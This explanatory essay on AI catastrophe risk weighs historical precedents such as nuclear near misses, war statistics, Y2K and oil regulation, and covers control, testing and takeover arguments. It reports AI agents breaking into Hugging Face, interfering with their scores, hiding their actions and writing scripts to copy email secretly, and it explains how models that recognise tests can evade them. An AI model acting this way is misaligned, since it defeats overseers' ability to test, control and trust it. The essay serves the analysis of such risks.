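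Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two governments agree on these points.

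VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Even then, a government couldn't warn its rival about an incident its companies had not yet noticed, as with the Hugging Face attack.

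The 15-day reporting deadline in California's law and the 72-hour deadline in New York's are also far too long for a crisis. American and Chinese experts say in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether it was an attack. One of the experts, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI systems attacking nuclear command networks on their own. He also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different practices.

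After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Because the agreement has no inspectors, it resembles the ban on biological weapons more than New START, but unlike that ban it is not in writing.

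Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The hotline of 1963 was also modest, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed nine years later. By then each side had satellites that could count the other's missile silos. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what its owner is training there.

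## How much does it prove that catastrophe has not happened so far?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Miron bets against catastrophe from AI because earlier prophecies of catastrophe failed, and he counts early fears of nuclear destruction among them. How much the record proves depends on how likely the world would have been to go this long without nuclear weapons being used in war if the danger had been high all along.

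### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it is 99 per cent in any one year and 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent, over 81 years.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
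| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis if it gives what happened less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, the record rules out a constant yearly risk only if that risk is above about 3.6 per cent.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that came up tails. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he accepts that nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, but thinks people can set outer limits. He considers 1 per cent a day far too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year, and one in a million a year too low, because it implies that deterrence could last for about a million years. Carl Lundgren put the chance of nuclear war over the first 66 years of the nuclear age at more than 50 per cent, an average of just over 1 per cent a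 year, and the absence of such a war is compatible with his estimate.

Survival is still some evidence of safety. Someone who thought in 1945 that yearly risks of 0.1 and 2 per cent were equally likely should now be 83 per cent confident in the lower one.

The calculation unrealistically assumes a constant risk. Only one country had the bomb until 1949, and counting from that year raises the limit to 3.8 per cent. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The record limits the total risk over the whole period but doesn't show how that risk was spread across the years, so it is weak evidence about next year's risk if weapons and rivalries have changed.

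The record for AI is much shorter. ChatGPT was released four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only a constant yearly risk above 53 per cent. The models have also changed so much that there is no reason to expect the risk to have stayed the same.

A long enough record without catastrophe can show that a risk is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping humans out each year, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million. The true annual risk is therefore almost certainly lower, but this reasoning applies only to dangers that existed throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes.

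### Is the long peace more than chance?

Wars between states go back much further than nuclear weapons. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied the 95 such wars between 1823 and 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He classed the deadliest quarter, each with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average interval |
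|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became about half as frequent after 1939. To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated histories in which large wars never became less likely. He kept the years in which the wars began, but gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the real ones. He found a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one from 1940 to 2003 in 62 per cent of these histories. Long quiet stretches are common because death tolls vary so much. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, while nearly half of the 95 wars killed fewer than 7,100.

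Clauset then extended the simulation into the future. If large wars keep occurring once every 12.8 years, that rate must last for about another century after 2003 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Having no large wars at all would shorten the time needed by only a few decades, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has already ruled that out. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model with information about who fought and why might reduce the time needed.

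Clauset's 62 per cent covers a quiet stretch at any point in the 181 years. People who credit nuclear weapons with the peace have a reason to start counting in the 1940s, and this makes the peace look less ordinary. If the 24 large wars had been scattered at random over the whole period, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of five or fewer beginning after 1939. That is suggestive, but many other things changed in the 1940s. Clauset accepts that the causes of war may have changed, though he thinks the change can't have been dramatic.

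In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argues that the decline is real and credits trade, democracy and changing attitudes, among other things. He often measures deaths as a share of world population. By that measure, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War would have killed 0.7 per cent of humanity in 1939 but only 0.2 per cent today. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Deaths per person show how likely an individual is to die in war, so they help in judging whether life has become safer, but they are less useful for judging whether another world war has become less likely.

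Pinker distrusts forecasts like Clauset's because he thinks data on the very largest events are too scattered to fit a smooth curve. If he is right, the same data also can't show that the danger of a huge war has gone away.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed with Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019). He looked at how often states used force against each other, relative to their opportunities to do so, and found no steady decline over two centuries. The rate fell only after the Cold War ended. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began. If he is right, the world's safety depends on wars not starting, because a new war could still grow as large as the earlier ones did.

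### Near misses

Hellman thinks we can learn more from the coin toss than whether it landed heads or tails. If the coin teeters on its edge before falling, we also learn that the result was close. Near misses are the equivalent in nuclear history, and researchers have listed about 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the submarine's officers, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, calmed him down. Other witnesses doubted that the captain had come so close to firing. The story became widely known only in 2002, which supports nuclear risk analyst James Scouras's advice that historians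 should revisit past close calls as new sources appear.

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack and found no sign of one.

The 1979 incident looks mostly like a safeguard working, since the military had several independent sensors so that one faulty system could not start a war. The submarine incident looks more like luck, because Arkhipov could easily have been on another vessel. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 fits both descriptions. He relied partly on instinct, but he also knew that a real first strike would probably involve more than five missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to respond.

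The risk of war depended on how dangerous each incident was as well as on how many there were. If each of the 60 had a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would was 6 per cent; if each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 45 per cent. To estimate the chance for each incident, investigators have to work out how many more things would have had to go wrong and whether those failures were independent. Four barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but much more often if the same political panic weakens all of them.

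### Only survivors can look back

People can study a catastrophe only if someone survives it, so the historical record can't include one that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this bias, called an observer selection effect, leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that could end humanity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

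In their example, an enormous eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 such worlds. Everyone lives in the 500 with no eruption, but people survive in only 50 of the 500 with one. Of the 550 worlds that still have people, 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took one in 11 as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, survivors would find none in their past, however common eruptions were.

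*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that a history of failed doomsday predictions is no comfort, because people can look back on such a history only in worlds where the predictions failed.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), replies that survival is evidence that the danger is low. Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. To judge whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11, they multiply the chance of one eruption, the 10 per cent chance of surviving it and the chance of ten quiet periods. The result is about 72 times larger if the chance is one in 11. The 10 per cent cancels out because it appears in both calculations, so the frequency in the record is a fair guide. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors of a dangerous world see too few disasters, but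 dangerous worlds also have far fewer survivors.

Thomas adds a thought experiment about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who watches Earth from Mars and would exist whatever happened to it. Jill can plainly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth, so he should draw the same conclusion, even though he could not have observed his own extinction.

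Thomas's reply rests on the disputed principle that people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence reject this in certain cases. The dispute hardly matters for ordinary historical disasters. If someone would be around to study the record after 90 per cent of nuclear wars, and the true yearly risk were 1 per cent, the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe would lower the apparent risk only to about 0.9 per cent.

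### When prevention looks like a false alarm

The absence of a disaster can also mislead people into thinking a precaution was unnecessary. Suppose engineers warn of a 10 per cent chance of disaster and their repairs reduce it to 1 per cent. There would be no disaster 90 per cent of the time without the repairs and 99 per cent with them, so the fact that none occurred is almost no evidence about whether the repairs were needed.

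The Y2K bug is the standard example. Pinker puts the worldwide cost at $100 billion, but the US Commerce Department estimated about that much for the United States alone. The consultancy Gartner had forecast $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Some systems did fail. A British hospital laboratory sent wrong Down's syndrome screening results to more than 150 pregnant women, and American intelligence lost some satellite data for several hours, apparently because of a faulty Y2K repair.

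Some evidence supports Pinker's comparison between countries that prepared and those that did not. Commentators at the time worried about Italy and Russia in particular, and neither suffered a serious breakdown. Pinker also argues that few programs both contained the bug and did calculations that depended on the current year, least of all programs built into machines such as lifts and pumps.

But countries benefited from each other's repairs. When an American company corrected a program and sent the new version to customers in 50 countries, all 50 benefited, including those that had spent nothing. Less prepared countries also tended to rely less on computers, and could fix what broke in the first days of January with methods others had already worked out. The comparison is good evidence that much of the later checking of individual machines was wasteful, but it can't show what would have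 happened if nobody had repaired the widely shared software.

### How often have expert warnings been right?

Two writers have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same warnings. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor describes a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. Will Petillo's list in *Memetic Judo #1* includes only warnings that many relevant experts supported.

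| Warning | Landau-Taylor | Petillo |
|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | False | False |
| Ozone loss | One of several pollution problems that industry could solve | Real, averted by cooperation |
| Climate change | Real but greatly exaggerated | Probably real, mostly averted |
| Nuclear war | Would not destroy civilisation | Real, averted so far |

Landau-Taylor and Petillo disagree partly about what counts as a failed warning. Landau-Taylor says that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution, so some of the prophecies he counts as failed were about problems that people solved after a warning. Petillo admits that he worked from memory and that his judgements are subjective. Calling climate change mostly averted is generous, given that emissions are still near their record high.

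Some warnings identified a real danger but overstated it. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy whole cities, but Europe recovered. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s was wrong, partly because plant breeders who feared famine had already developed more productive wheat and rice.

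Landau-Taylor's most useful criticism is that experts often show a catastrophe is possible under certain assumptions, and then they or their popularisers say it will come within a decade or two, with little further argument. He still recommends judging each warning on its technical merits.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013), writing for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases in which critics said a false alarm had prompted regulation. They judged only four to be clear false alarms, including the 1976 American swine flu vaccination campaign. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled whether it was. But the cases mainly concerned health and environmental hazards, and none involved a prediction that civilisation would end. Nobody has made a comparable count of such predictions, so the share that proved wrong is unknown.

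## In what ways is advanced AI unlike all four precedents?

Even a complete count of past warnings would help with AI only if AI were the same sort of danger. Climate change, oil spills, cyberattacks and world wars differ greatly from one another, and AI has something in common with each. But some features of advanced AI are absent or nearly absent from all four, and they affect whether a policy that worked against those dangers would work for AI.

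### Systems that can evade checks

An AI system itself may act differently during a check, and the UN panel says leading systems are getting better at this. With oil, only the people involved could change their behavior for an inspector, as the engineers with magic pipes did, and regulators have long experience of dealing with people.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches nine dangerous models out of ten without failing any safe ones. Then 10 of the 910 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches 45 of the other 50, so 55 of the 955 that pass are dangerous, or nearly 6 per cent. The 50 that recognise the test pass every time, so however often the developer repeats it, at least 5 per cent of the models that pass will be dangerous.

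The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also worked against the checks on them. Some tried to interfere with their scores, and others looked for ways to alter or conceal what they had done, according to The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

Safety measures can change how a model behaves. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in text that a model reads).

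Some critics object to calling any of this rebellion. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have long debated environmental risk, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

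The critics may well be right that AI lacks volition, but a system without volition can still make a test unreliable by behaving differently during it. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the people responsible and the code. An AI model can pick up similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and testing a dangerous model in ordinary use puts the public at risk.

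A better reply is that developers can contain a model, whatever it has learned. Like a separate ballast tank, containment works without the cooperation of what it contains. But it fails if the model can find a gap, as the agents did in July.

### Slow rules and fast systems

The length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to figures the UN panel cited. The table shows how many doublings would fit into the time governments took to turn earlier warnings into rules.

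| Warning | Rule | Time taken | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists link CFCs to ozone loss (1974) | Montreal Protocol signed (1987) | 13 years | 22 to 39 |
| First IPCC report (1990) | No binding worldwide limit on emissions | 36 years so far | 62 to 108 |
| Torrey Canyon spill (1967) | Compulsory tanker insurance (1975) | 8 years | 14 to 24 |
| Exxon Valdez spill (1989) | Oil Pollution Act (1990) | 17 months | 2 to 4 |
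| Morris worm (1988) | EU rules on secure software (December 2027) | 39 years | 67 to 117 |
| Bombing of Hiroshima (1945) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | 25 years | 43 to 75 |

Twenty-two doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about 2,000 years of full-time work, which is a reason not to read the table as a forecast. Growth could slow if chips, electricity or money run short. The tests also consist mostly of software problems with clear answers, and solving them does not imply the ability to cause a catastrophe. The table illustrates only that rules made at the pace of the ozone treaty might apply to systems very different from the ones that prompted them.

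The starting dates are also debatable. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that warnings about AI are not new, and cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If we count from 2014, the warning about AI is 12 years old, nearly as old as the warning about CFCs was when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The European Union already has binding rules for the largest models.

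In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) writes that the key difference between AI and nuclear technology is how fast AI spreads. He thinks AI governance must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. According to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official now at Oxford, says that comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions creates a false sense of security.

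Governments can act faster when they already have the legal power, as the US Commerce Department did over chips this autumn. They can also write rules that don't depend on AI systems having a particular level of ability. For instance, a duty to present a safety case before each release would still apply after ability had doubled several times, though officials would have to judge arguments about systems they had never seen.

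### Would there be a second attempt?

Large tanker spills were once common, and investigators could study each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI developers may not be able to learn this way. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but will eventually have to rely on those methods with a system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, the system could stop anyone from correcting it, and nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour by the weaker systems proves little, because those systems had no chance of succeeding at anything worse.

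Suppose safety methods have a 95 per cent chance of working for each new model, independently of the others. If people can recover from failures, they can expect about one setback in every 20 models. If they cannot recover from even one, their chance of getting through all 20 is about 36 per cent.

The opposing view is that AI's harms will grow roughly in step with its abilities, so moderately capable systems will fail in moderately harmful ways first. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call this the continuity hypothesis. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they argue that this year's incidents support it, because the public learned what agents were doing while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

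80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* accepts that the incidents did little damage but says we can't count on that in future. The incidents also went unnoticed for longer than they should have. According to Hindustan Times, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

The incidents are good evidence that small failures are coming before large ones, but weaker evidence that developers will learn the right lesson from them. If a company trains a model to stop doing whatever investigators noticed, the next model may have safer aims, or it may only show fewer signs of unsafe ones.

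Even a gradual loss of control may be hard to reverse. People could rely on AI systems a little more each year and check them a little less, without any single failure alarming enough to make them stop. Climate change has also been gradual, yet it has been hard to stop.

### Experts who disagree and benefits in private hands

Experts disagree about whether the worst danger from AI exists at all, whereas nobody doubted that the oil on Cornwall's beaches was real. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent, an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable". Prospect objects mainly to how the industry has framed the debate, and cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about whom news coverage treats as an expert. Rosen says that top experts also disagree about whether anyone can make AI reliably follow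 human intentions.

Governments sometimes act before the science is certain, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Research flights through the ozone hole soon established its cause, but no instrument can measure the chance that a future AI model will escape control.

Disagreement about that chance matters less when a measure is worth taking on almost any estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, but they support many of the same policies as people who fear extinction.

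AI's benefits are large and widely spread, and private companies supply most of them. This was also true of oil and software, so AI differs from them in degree. But tanker rules didn't change the oil customers received, while restrictions on a general-purpose model could affect medicine, education and programming at once. Users can also become attached to a particular model. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts that when OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o, people who had built their work around it protested until the company brought it back.

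Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and argue that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right. They would treat such systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They say that laws that treat AI as a product tend to examine particular uses after developers have made the most important decisions. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood.

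This approach risks making it easier for a company to avoid blame. After the July break-in, some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. A court can fine a company or order it to change its practices, but it can't do either to a model.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The fullest argument that AI does not need exceptional treatment is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

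Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that adoption is slow. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then other organisations have to change how they work before the products have much effect. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the transformation to take decades. One of their examples is ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Most people had not made a habit of using these models, even though they were available. Before OpenAI changed the service in 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of its free users and 7 per cent of its paying users chose them on a given day, according to figures from Sam Altman that O'Reilly reports.

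They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. Narayanan expects adoption to stay slow even if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce before using a new tool. To deal with misuse, they prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society, to keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, which they think depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could at least rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, whereas rivals can match the best AI models within months.

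They also think drastic measures have drawbacks that people overlook. A ban on releasing a model restricts a company that has harmed nobody and deprives users of the model's benefits, based only on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the ban does this harm without preventing any. On a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we’re on track."

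The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the case but asks what happens if it is wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks AI's risks are unusual because new abilities can surprise even the developers, and he believes this justifies stopping companies from selling products the government finds too dangerous. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

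### What the events of 2026 do to that case

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so slow adoption could not have helped. In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

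They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that improving these methods will probably achieve more than trying to give models better aims. They want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do and to meet standards for managing safety. On this view, July's failure was ordinary negligence, for which societies already have remedies.

That is a plausible reading of July, but it makes the theory less reassuring. The original essay said that keeping control would take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were saying that control was not a solved problem, and that more capable agents would stay controllable only if people invested enough in it. The oil precedent suggests that knowing about a precaution is not enough either, since most tanker owners installed segregated ballast tanks only when ports could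 detain ships without them. American AI developers still face no comparable duty. Kapoor and Narayanan say that whether companies change their behaviour will test their framework.

Makrehchi suggests five signs that AI is still following the usual pattern: simple trends still predict performance; people still oversee any improvements that AI makes to itself; audits and incident reports reduce harm; computing power, energy and data still limit progress; and labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years. Hacking ability does not clearly show the first sign, since some recent models exceeded the trends that the AI Security Institute had estimated. Computing power still seems to limit progress, since chips are scarce enough for governments to fight over.

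### A separate precedent for each danger

If no past case resembles AI as a whole, one can look for a precedent for each way it might go wrong. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay James Miller wrote with extensive help from AI, lists thirteen risks from superintelligence and gives several historical or natural examples of each.

| Risk | Some of Miller's precedents |
|---|---|
| A more capable newcomer takes control | Cortés and the Aztecs, Pizarro and the Incas, rats on islands |
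| Systems with different goals all seek power | Revolutionary movements, religious orders, cancer |
| People depend on a system too much to switch it off | Banks too big to fail, air traffic control, hospital records |
| A creation drifts from its founders' aims | Harvard College, the Franciscan order |

The examples of dependence are the most persuasive because they apply even if AI is no cleverer than people and has no aims of its own. One is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Engineers designed it in 1989 with no built-in security, assuming that its users could trust one another. Mistakes and deliberate attacks have since diverted the traffic of whole countries. Nobody can switch it off and start again without stopping the internet, so engineers add partial fixes.

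The catalogue's weakness is that Miller chose cases that went badly. A reader commenting on *Precedents for the Unprecedented* agrees that some successful defences would have made it stronger. Miller cites the European conquest of Africa, for example, but Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. The body also destroys many abnormal cells before they become tumours. Without such cases, the list can show how a stronger newcomer might win but not how often one does.

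*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* warns that stories convey risks well but predict the future badly, because most are too specific to be probable. A story with five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, has a 17 per cent chance of coming true. A long list of stories partly makes up for this, because only one has to come true for a catastrophe to happen. Thirteen independent risks of 1 per cent each give a 12 per cent chance that at least one happens, though Miller's risks overlap, so their combined chance would be lower.

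People usually estimate a probability from past cases by counting how often something happened in a whole class of similar events. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected possible classes for AI and believed nobody had tried this before, largely because superhuman AI is unprecedented.

Choosing a reference class also means deciding whose experience to count. Makrehchi lists the contact between Europe and the Americas after 1492 among the upheavals that societies eventually absorbed, while Miller uses the conquests that followed as precedents for a takeover by AI. Makrehchi's description fits the European states but not the Aztec and Inca empires, which did not survive.
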